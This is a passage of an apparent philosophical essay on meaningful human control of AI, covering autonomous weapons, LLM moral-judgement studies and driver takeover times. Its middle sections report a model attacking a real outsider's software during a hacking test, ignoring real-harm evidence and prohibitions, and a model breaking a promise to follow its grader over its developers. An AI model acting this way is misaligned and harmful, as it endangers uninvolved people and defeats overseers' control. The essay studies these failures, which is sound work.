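3. A person's own life matters to them partly because they know they will die, and partly because they have chosen projects, worked at them and suffered when they failed.
4. A machine has no sense of its own mortality and no projects of this kind.
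5. A machine therefore cannot understand the gravity of killing.

They consider a machine worse off in this respect than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. They conclude that soldiers cannot give up their rights to a machine, and that an officer cannot pass on the permission to kill, just as a business executive with authority to negotiate a deal cannot hand the negotiation to her seven-year-old daughter. In their view, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon breaks the contract and treats the enemy with disrespect, even if the weapon picks only lawful targets.

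The second step is the most doubtful. Someone who believes in an afterlife and has no fear of dying can surely understand why murder is wrong. Skerker and colleagues could reply that she still values her projects. But then mortality is not essential, and we would need to know why an agent must have felt the importance of its own projects to grasp the importance of someone else's.

Semler discusses a similar argument about colour. A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies can learn that red is the colour of blood, that it suggests danger and that blue calms people. She misses something, but it would be strange to say that she has no concept of red. Similarly, an agent that had never feared death might lack part of what people know about dying and still know enough to see why killing is wrong. Semler's comparison leaves open how much knowledge is enough.

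Skerker and colleagues also face a dilemma, raised by a referee. If a weapon is not sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it is a mere tool, and the soldier who uses it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough, perhaps it understands the value of life, and soldiers could give up their rights to it.

They reply that soldiers break the rules through three kinds of mistake. Empirical mistakes concern the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun. Practical mistakes occur when someone judges correctly but reacts too slowly or misses the target. Moral mistakes occur when someone knows all the facts but weighs them wrongly. They say that a machine with no capacity for moral judgement could still follow the rules at least as well as soldiers do, because it makes fewer empirical and practical mistakes.

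For example, suppose that soldiers kill 100 people unlawfully in a campaign, 70 through empirical mistakes, 20 through practical mistakes and 10 through moral mistakes. If a machine made a tenth as many empirical and practical mistakes but twice as many moral ones, it would kill 7 + 2 + 20 = 29 people unlawfully. It would comply with the law much better overall, but much worse in the cases that require someone to weigh reasons.

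The reply protects Skerker and colleagues' argument about rights, but it weakens the argument about control. They accept that a machine with no understanding of human life might respond to the moral rules of war as reliably as people do. They also grant, for the sake of argument, that a future weapon might act just as a morally responsible agent would. So although they argue strongly that machines lack moral understanding, they do not hold that correct behaviour depends on it.

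### What was foreseeable, and when

The third premise covers foreseeable AI as well as present AI, and much of its support comes from old forecasts. Purves and colleagues explained in a 2015 note that they had in mind autonomous weapons with very narrow abilities, which could not play chess well, diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms or pass for a person in conversation. A general-purpose language model can now do most of these things. Skerker and colleagues, citing a book from 2014, wrote that even the most optimistic AI researchers thought machines with the necessary mental states were decades away.

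Later progress does not refute these authors, since a machine can converse well without feeling or valuing anything. But nobody can rely on their forecasts to show what is foreseeable today. To defend the third premise now, a critic needs either evidence from current systems or a reason why no machine could ever have moral understanding.

Semler takes no position on whether existing systems have moral concepts, but describes some testable requirements for having them. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. An agent with moral concepts should be able to recombine them in the same way, and to tell moral rules from conventions. These requirements are demanding, but they concern abilities, so they do not exclude machines in advance.

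The critics' argument therefore depends on what they mean by moral understanding. If they mean a set of abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and applying the explanation to new cases, a machine plausibly needs them to respond well in unfamiliar situations, but whether machines have them is an open question. Machines more plausibly lack moral understanding if it means an appreciation that comes only from having a life to lose, but it is doubtful that a machine needs this appreciation for its behavior to covary with moral reasons. The argument works only if moral understanding means something that covariation requires and machines lack, and none of these writers supplies such a meaning.

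### Whether weapons decide at all

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a machine can be "left to decide". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller challenged this assumption in a 2023 article on the idea that autonomous weapons are unacceptable because they are not human, an idea he thinks underlies nearly every criticism of them. He argued that people who say killing requires moral judgement assume that a weapon decides to take a life much as a person would. In his view, this treats the machine as a person, when it is humans who determine which kinds of people and objects a weapon will attack, and the weapon carries out their choice.

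Heller also pointed to older practices in which nobody picks the individual victim. In reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot into an area to find out whether the enemy is there. CAPTOR, a naval mine, releases a torpedo when it detects a suitable target.

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of war and ethics, answered him in a 2025 symposium. They agree that machines do not decide as humans do, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They object that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement. Soldiers who fire into an area may not know whom they will hit, but they know what a human target is and what it means to kill one. A machine cannot understand this, so Schwarz and Renic argue that nobody should let it pick specific targets from broad criteria.

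The accuracy of Heller's description depends largely on how broad the criteria are. It is accurate if a navy programs a mine to attack any submarine that enters a certain strait, because people have made nearly all the choices that matter. But if an army programs a weapon to attack anyone who poses a threat, people have left much of the choice open, and the weapon's software must determine who counts as a threat. That difference matters morally whether or not we call what the software does a decision. The critics could reword their conclusion to refer to systems that select targets no person has chosen.

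In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, his reply to the symposium, Heller (2025) says that his critics, including the lawyer Marta Bo, assume that obeying the laws of war takes human judgement but never show why. The laws of war divide people and things into paired categories, such as combatant and civilian, usually by what anyone can see. Soldiers in uniform are lawful targets even if they have no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller argues that people can obey these laws precisely because they seldom have to guess at anyone's state of mind.

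On this account, a weapon could respond to the legally relevant facts by recognising objects and gestures, with no moral understanding. Heller accepts that there are exceptions where human judgement is necessary, since it can be hard to tell whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. His example is two boys playing with toy guns.

This is a good answer to the claim that every rule of war requires understanding. It is less convincing for proportionality, because nothing visible at the target shows whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive. The tracking condition also covers moral reasons that the law does not. A uniformed cook fetching water is a lawful target, but a commander might have good moral reasons to spare him, and a weapon that had learned only to recognise uniforms would not respond to those reasons.

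Heller wants to judge autonomous weapons by their results. He would let a state use one in a given situation only if the state can show that the weapon obeys the laws of war there at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks weapons might meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If such weapons can never reduce suffering, he says he will join the campaign to ban them.

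Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller's optimism rests partly on weak evidence. Heller had relied on a company's promotional video, for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels, to claim that machines will be good at telling real guns from fake ones. He now concedes that people should distrust corporate claims, but answers that soldiers are biased too and that no army can train them under a realistic fear of death. Human judgement can also be hasty. Schwarz and Renic themselves describe people who approve as many as 80 machine-suggested targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

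Heller's test is a sensible minimum, but a weapon could pass it without tracking moral reasons. A machine that unlawfully killed 29 people where soldiers would have killed 100 would pass easily, even if it were worse than soldiers at weighing reasons. The test also doesn't determine who is responsible for the 29 deaths.

### A machine that did understand

Suppose the critics are wrong about what machines can become, and a city installs an ambulance dispatch system that fully understands moral reasons. It knows why one patient's need outweighs another's, and it applies the same reasons correctly to emergencies nobody had anticipated. It meets the tracking condition on every call, and no human takes part in any of its decisions.

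Robbins noticed this possibility, and it creates a dilemma. If a machine without moral understanding cannot track moral reasons, it is not under meaningful human control. If a machine does understand them, it can meet the tracking condition on its own, and it is unclear what makes the control human. We would not normally say that a hospital director controls a doctor's decisions merely because the doctor responds to good reasons; we would say that the doctor does.

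Such a machine might even be responsible for its own actions. Skerker and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon with nearly human agency. They note that this responsibility gap would disappear if the weapon were a full moral agent. But the machine would then be responsible instead of a person.

The condition's reference to human moral reasons does not help much, because a patient's need for an ambulance is an agent-neutral reason and does not tie the machine to any particular person.

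The tracing condition gives Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven a better answer, since they never claimed that tracking alone was sufficient. The condition requires someone to understand both the system and their own moral position. In the example, this could be the medical director who chose to install the system. If a patient dies waiting, the family can hold the director responsible, and the director knew this when deciding to install it.

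This answer works well for responsibility, because directors are already responsible for whom they appoint and how they supervise them, without making every decision themselves. It is harder to say whether the director understands the machine well enough. As Robbins reports it, the condition does not require the director to know how the machine arrived at a particular output. But a machine that applies moral grounds to new emergencies will sometimes do things that nobody worked out beforehand, and the director will be less able to predict them the more the machine's judgement exceeds their own.

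It is also doubtful that tracing makes the machine's decisions human ones. Suppose the machine sends the only free ambulance one night to a child who is unlikely to survive, while the director, who would have sent it to someone else, is asleep. Supporters can point out that Fischer's driver with the faulty steering guides the car without being able to make it go left. But that driver turns the wheel in response to reasons, whereas in the ambulance case the machine, not the director, is the one responding.

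To count the ambulance system's choice between the two patients as the director's, we would have to treat the system as part of the mechanism through which the director acts. That is fairly easy to accept for a coin or a thermometer, because neither has a judgement that could compete with its user's. It becomes harder as the machine understands more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore fits a machine whose behaviour merely covaries with moral reasons better than one that grasps them. The family of the patient who was left waiting could use tracing to find out whom to hold responsible, but tracing would not make the choice the director's.

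## What tests of current AI systems show

Researchers can test parts of the tracking condition without settling what moral understanding is. They can change a morally relevant fact and check whether a system's behaviour changes, or change an irrelevant one and check whether it stays the same. They can also give a system conflicting wishes from two people and see whose it follows. Most of the systems they have tested are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text. In some tests, researchers ask a model what someone should do, while in others they give it a task and record what it does.

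### Relevant and irrelevant changes

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether context changes models' moral judgements. They took 302 dilemmas in which one of two options breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages, and wrote up to three variations of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. They put each version to 22 models 60 times. Most variations made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule.

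Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers changed most when the victims were family or friends (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs.

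It is hard to say whether these shifts count as success, because the two-part measure of tracking described earlier requires knowing whether the added details are morally relevant. Describing the hostages' screams does not change how many will die, and Sauter and Schirmer deliberately kept the consequences of each option the same. Philosophers also disagree about whether people may break a rule for their family that they should keep for strangers. The study shows that the models' answers depend on such details, but it does not establish whether they do so in the right way.

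Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed material that clearly should make no difference before moral questions. They used 30 short texts and 30 images, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a picture of garbage. Some of the questions had a clearly better answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, an average of 29.7 points less likely to choose the better option than it was with no added text. Compared with neutral texts, such as an account of getting ready for work, unpleasant ones lowered this probability by no more than about 9 points for any of the models. Most of Llama's drop must therefore have come from having any extra text at all.

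On questions without a clearly better answer, irrelevant texts moved the choices of the four models tested by 10 to 21 points on average. This is less worrying if the options are on a par, since the reasons then allow either choice. Three of the four models were very small by current standards, and on these questions they had to answer without first working through the problem. The best current models may be more stable.

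*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested whether eight models could pick out the morally relevant features of a situation when the description also contained noise. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had much less effect on the moral content of their lists.

A model's advice can also change with the wording of a question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models favoured doing nothing more often than people did. In a second study with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". Such a model might say no when a nurse asks whether she should report a careless colleague,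 and also say no if she asks whether she should keep quiet. Her options and the reasons for them are the same in both cases, so a system that tracked those reasons would give consistent advice.

### Listing the considerations

A model could give unstable verdicts and still know a lot about morality. *MoReBench* (2025) uses 1,000 scenarios to test how models reason about dilemmas, whichever option they choose. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid. Another language model checks which criteria a response meets.

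MoReBench tested 14 models on half of its scenarios and scored the text they produced while working towards an answer. On average, the models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores were not clearly related to their performance in mathematics or programming. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, possibly because the smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning.

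These low scores are partly a product of the test. The researchers asked experts to write high-quality moral reasoning of about 500 words for 30 of the scenarios. These essays scored only 0.53 to 0.55 on average, where a response that met every criterion would score 1. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, and a good short essay will leave some out.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. In a sample of 100 scenarios, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the content of the human lists, while the same models' ordinary answers had covered only 68.2% to 71.9%. Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 cases in which a consideration appeared only in the model's list, and 2,542 in which one appeared only in the philosopher's.

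Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about morality much better than MoReBench suggested. They make a strong case that the models can identify which considerations matter, but their test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the human criteria, almost as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Shaw and colleagues' experiments, a version of this small model became far less likely to choose the clearly better option after reading an irrelevant story. The model can apparently produce a good list of moral considerations without being able to use them reliably when it chooses.

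In practice, a system must also notice the considerations without being asked to list them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that many tests use scenarios that already highlight the moral features. They also want to test whether models recognise that they need more information. A care robot whose patient is in pain but too proud to say so would have to pick this up from hours of conversation about other things, and perhaps ask.

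### Competence and imitation

Language models are trained on much moral philosophy and everyday moral argument, so a good answer may imitate one that a person wrote. In a 2026 roadmap for evaluating models, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises what they call the facsimile problem, the worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

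Many textbooks discuss a man who must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. If a researcher changed the story so that the pharmacist offered him the drug for free, a model that relied on the familiar version might still weigh property against life, although the man would no longer have any reason to steal. A model that responded to the reasons would tell him to accept the offer.

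Haas and colleagues describe two further difficulties, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports. Moral decisions depend on many considerations, including non-moral ones, so it is hard to tell which produced an answer. Models can also answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. If a model defends a lie on utilitarian grounds in one conversation and condemns it on Kantian grounds in another, we can infer little from either answer about what it would do in a third.

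Changing a familiar case can expose crude imitation, but not all imitation. Researchers usually cannot check all of a model's training data, so a case they think is new may resemble one in it. A good enough imitation would also pass any test. Undetected imitation matters less for the tracking condition, which requires only covariation, than for a theory of moral understanding. Imitation becomes a problem for control when it fails, as it would for Gudmunsen's Moral Decision Machine in a case unlike any in its database.

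### When the facts changed and the behaviour did not

All of the tests so far examined what models write about moral questions. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered by accident how one model acts when a task gives it a reason to harm someone. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

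During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's test of whether the model would have stopped if given evidence that they were real. The researchers went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary that the model used to keep track of its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could harm nobody, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

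After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. After they added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This test is close to the kind the tracking condition calls for, because the researchers changed a morally relevant fact while keeping the task the same. Learning that the target was a real person should have been a strong reason to stop, but adding that fact made no measurable difference to the attacks. An explicit prohibition made a large difference, but not a sufficient one. People can use prohibitions to control a machine only in situations they have foreseen, and nobody at AISI had foreseen this one.

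The model may have failed to track the facts, because it kept treating the maintainer as simulated despite the evidence, or it may have had the facts right and failed to respond to the reason they gave it. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to defend the idea that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, which they call a form of "motivated reasoning". Yet in many other runs, models attacked without mentioning possible harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

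Other models besides Mythos 5 had this problem. The researchers ran a version of this test on seven models, and six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

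Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model faced a difficult hacking exercise and could attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each of eight models attempted the attack and the main reason that appeared in the model's reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
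| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attacked during the test, but this result has different implications for each model. GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if someone removed the obstacles. A system that refrains because an attack is difficult does not track the moral reason against attacking, even if it never does anything wrong during the test.

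Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently towards a real target. Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of alignment, that is, of whether it acts as people intend. The newer Claude models wrote this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether these models have become better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

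All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, where parts of the environment are often simulated, so a model has more reason to doubt that a target is real than it would elsewhere. But the pattern has also appeared outside AISI's test. In an earlier review of separate incidents, Anthropic found that its models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm while narrowly pursuing a task.

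### Whose wishes the behaviour follows

Mythos 5 at least seems to have been trying to complete the task people had set. A system might also respond very precisely to the wrong party's wishes. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what people want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what people want.

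Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted, but never how an AI system had behaved.

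Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The researchers ran each condition about 300 times and recorded how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

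The early version was 16 points more likely to break its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the late version was 78 points more likely. In one run, the late version reasoned that OpenAI's leadership would regard a broken commitment as a serious failure, but that the grader would check only whether the code worked. It then broke its promise.

A developer who tested honesty only with a grader that rewards it could easily have missed this. In that setting, the late version breaks its promise in only 9% of runs, compared with 24% for the early one, so training seems to have made the model more honest. The model resembles the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them. Honesty and the grader's approval normally go together, so only a test that separates them can show which one the model follows.

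The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 kinds of task, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between those other parties changed comparatively little. The method also worked fairly well on models that the researchers had trained to please a particular party, though it often failed to identify the one trained to please users.

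Højmark and colleagues studied one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the o3 released to the public did have safety training. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but not that current products have it. It also complicates the question of whose reasons a system tracks. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted designers to choose between the reasons of drivers, companies and lawmakers. The late version of o3 followed what a scoring program rewarded, which nobody had chosen as the reasons it should track.

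### Stating a reason and acting on it

In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, Mythos 5 looks receptive to a moral reason, because it recognised the reason when asked, but not reactive to it. The shoplifter described earlier also recognised a reason without acting on it, but did not lack moral understanding. The attacks therefore do not prove that Mythos 5 fails to understand why it is wrong to harm a stranger. It could have learned its correct answers by imitation, so they do not prove that it understands this either.

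The comparison with the shoplifter is limited. The answers in Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview are supposed to reveal the mechanism that leads the person to act, but it is doubtful that these models' answers do the same. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the interview and the attack involve partly different processes, and the answers in the interview are weak evidence about the process behind the attack.

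The results are most relevant to the critics' third premise, that no present or foreseeable AI system has moral understanding. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Hills proposes, this premise is now hard to defend without qualification, because models can explain moral verdicts and list the grounds for them about as fully as philosophers do. But models are much less reliable at applying those grounds when a question is reworded or when the grounds conflict with their task. If understanding requires having felt pain or having a life to lose, these experiments are not relevant to whether AI systems have it.

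The second premise, that nothing can respond to moral reasons without understanding them, is harder to test. To refute it, researchers would need a system that everyone agreed had no moral understanding but that still responded well in unfamiliar situations. The gap between answers and actions does not refute it, because the premise is only that understanding is necessary for responding, not that it is sufficient.

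Critics can reach part of their conclusion without either of these premises. Mythos 5 did not respond to an important moral reason when left to decide for itself in AISI's scenario, so by the tracking condition alone it was not under meaningful human control there. Unlike the critics' argument, this verdict applies only to tested systems and situations, and a later model could meet the condition. To show that it does, its makers would need evidence of how it behaves when the facts change and it has no sign that anyone is testing it. Asking the model would not be enough, since Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway.

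## Whether people and machines together can track what the machine cannot

Mythos 5 was choosing its own steps when it attacked a stranger's software project. Supporters of the tracking condition could say that the whole sociotechnical system has to respond to moral reasons, not the model alone. In their view, the machine doesn't need to understand those reasons if the people in the system do and can make its behaviour depend on them.

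This defence is attractive because it lets the critics keep two of their premises, that nothing can respond to moral reasons without understanding them and that no machine understands them. Even if both are true, it follows only that a machine cannot meet the condition without people, which supporters can accept.

### Which system has to track

Some of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote supports this reading, and some counts against it. When they introduce tracking, they describe the system whose behaviour must covary with moral reasons as "the human operators, and the complex system, including interfaces that support decision-making". Their formal statement of the condition applies to any "decision-making system", which could easily include a command post and its staff.

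In their abstract, however, they write that the system must respond to "the relevant moral reasons of the humans designing and deploying the system", which places those people outside the system. In their first guideline for designers, they likewise say that the autonomous system itself should "track the relevant human (moral) reasons". They also agree with critics of autonomous weapons that "current robotic systems are not able to honor the dual-tracking relation", a judgment about the robots alone, without their crews.

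Later writers mostly chose the wider reading. According to *An absurdist ethics of AI*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that the system is the whole social arrangement around the AI, such as the chain from its developer to a government that uses it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) reworded the condition to apply to a "human-AI system", in which people and algorithms interact during operation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with swarms of machines in emergencies, adds that the team has to separate moral tasks, which people keep, from technical tasks, which they can delegate.

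The wider reading, which counts the people whose reasons matter as part of the system, could make the condition too easy to meet. Almost any machine might seem to pass if someone with a conscience were nearby. To meet the condition, that person's understanding must also affect what the system does. The person who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on may understand why nobody should bomb a hospital, but his understanding has no effect on what the weapon hits. The staff at AISI surely understood why it is wrong to attack an uninvolved programmer, yet their understanding did not stop Mythos 5 from trying.

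A sociotechnical system tracks a reason only if someone's understanding affects the outcome. Someone has to learn the relevant facts, see what they count for or against, and change what the machine does before it is too late.

### Four properties of a system under control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers at Delft, tried to turn this idea into requirements that engineers could work with. They asked, among other things, whether the tracking condition means that every AI system must be morally sensitive. They answered with four properties, which leave moral responsibility entirely to people:

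1. The system has an explicitly defined domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other, the task and the surroundings.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control the system to be able to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

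The group brainstormed this list from the tracking and tracing conditions. They did not compare successful systems with failed ones, so the list is a reasoned proposal, not an experimental finding.

One of their two examples is an automated car that can normally complete a trip by itself. The driver may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and take over on request. When the car needs help, it shows a message and sounds a loud alarm, but it does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone.

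The first property extends the operational design domain, which engineers already use to specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which an automated car can function. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a moral version that also covers what the car ought to do. People can injure others with a hammer, for example, but they ought not to. The car's makers would consult those affected and write down reasons such as safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. These reasons can conflict. An 80-year-old with slow reactions, for instance, may gain the most independence by using the car but also be the least able to take over the driving.

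The group expects the boundaries of this domain to stay blurred, because people disagree about morality and many moral considerations cannot be measured. They therefore want people, not the AI, to decide when the system should leave it.

The second property requires the driver and the car to have compatible models of who is in charge. The most dangerous mismatch occurs when the driver believes the car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it. The advertising makes this mistake more likely. The makers must also decide what the car should register about pedestrians. Position and direction of movement may be enough, or the car may also need to estimate age and intentions, since a small child is more likely to run into the road.

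The third property can be written as a simple rule:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The third property requires that nobody have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The driver of this car has full authority, because they can brake or steer at any time. But after an hour of passive watching, they may have lost track of the surrounding traffic, and years of such driving may have weakened their skills. The car doesn't check for either problem. Even if the manual clearly tells drivers to stay alert, the driver could easily have more responsibility than ability in an emergency, so the car as described does not reliably have the third property.

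The fourth property requires links in two directions. Suppose the car hits a cyclist who is pulling a trailer, because its training data contained no trailers. Investigators should be able to trace the collision back to whoever decided that the data were good enough. That person should also have known at the time that they were responsible for the decision's effects on cyclists. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be stricter than the original tracing condition. It is also hard to meet when dozens of people, sensors and programs contribute to one outcome.

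They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, and improving any of them gives people more control, but the group does not specify how much is enough. The third property matters most to the critics' argument, because the defence relies on people to supply the understanding that the car lacks, and whether they can depends on how quickly they work out what is happening.

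### How long it takes to understand a road

Citing a 2017 study of drivers in automated cars, Robbins wrote in 2023 that a driver needs 8 to 15 seconds on average to become aware of the situation after a signal to take over. If he is right, drivers often cannot supply a moral reason in time, because many collisions develop in a second or two.

Other studies give very different figures, mainly because they measure different things. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which the average for each study ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and the overall average was 2.72 seconds. In 1,143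 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds.

But a driver can turn the wheel before understanding the situation. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulator experiment that tracked drivers' eyes to see whether they anticipated hazards that had not yet appeared. Drivers who had been in control all along detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who got four seconds' warning before taking over. Drivers taking over needed at least eight seconds' warning to do as well. Some of the same researchers worked on the study that Robbins cited.

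The lower end of Robbins's range is therefore well supported as an estimate of how long understanding takes, though eight seconds was a minimum in this experiment, not an average. His range is also narrower than the variation between studies. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives 3 to 20 seconds for regaining awareness. The 2.72-second average measures when drivers start to act, so quoting it alone would make the problem look much smaller than it is.

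Liang and colleagues describe the end of the takeover time as the point when a driver starts to have meaningful human control. By the standard of the tracking condition, this is too early. A driver who swerves after two seconds to avoid a box on the road, without noticing the motorcyclist in the next lane, has acted consciously but has not responded to the most important reason.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. In an experiment reported in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* treats the 2.72-second average as the minimum time for a safe takeover, but a car that allowed only that long would give slower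 drivers too little time. When a situation caused the two real cars tested in that study to leave their lane, they warned the driver only about half a second beforehand.

More warning helps drivers take over, but only up to a point. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and unnecessarily long warnings make takeovers worse. They recommend that cars predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer. This is sensible, but the car would have to detect a situation it couldn't handle early enough to give that warning. At 70 mph, an eight-second warning would require detecting it about 250 metres ahead.

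Drivers can also fail to step in when they have only just handed control to the car. In March 2019, Jeremy Banner died in Florida when his Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry that had turned onto the road. He had switched on the car's autopilot only ten seconds earlier, according to TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*.

Extra time does not solve the problem if people don't use it to think. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' second example, software scores video interviews with job applicants. A manager with final authority has hours to look at the scores but may simply approve the software's recommendations. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that people would need a long time to form a complete picture of a complex situation, which is why organisations use AI. Someone who examined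 every case thoroughly enough to supply all the moral understanding would lose much of the benefit of using the machine.

### Giving the reasons in advance

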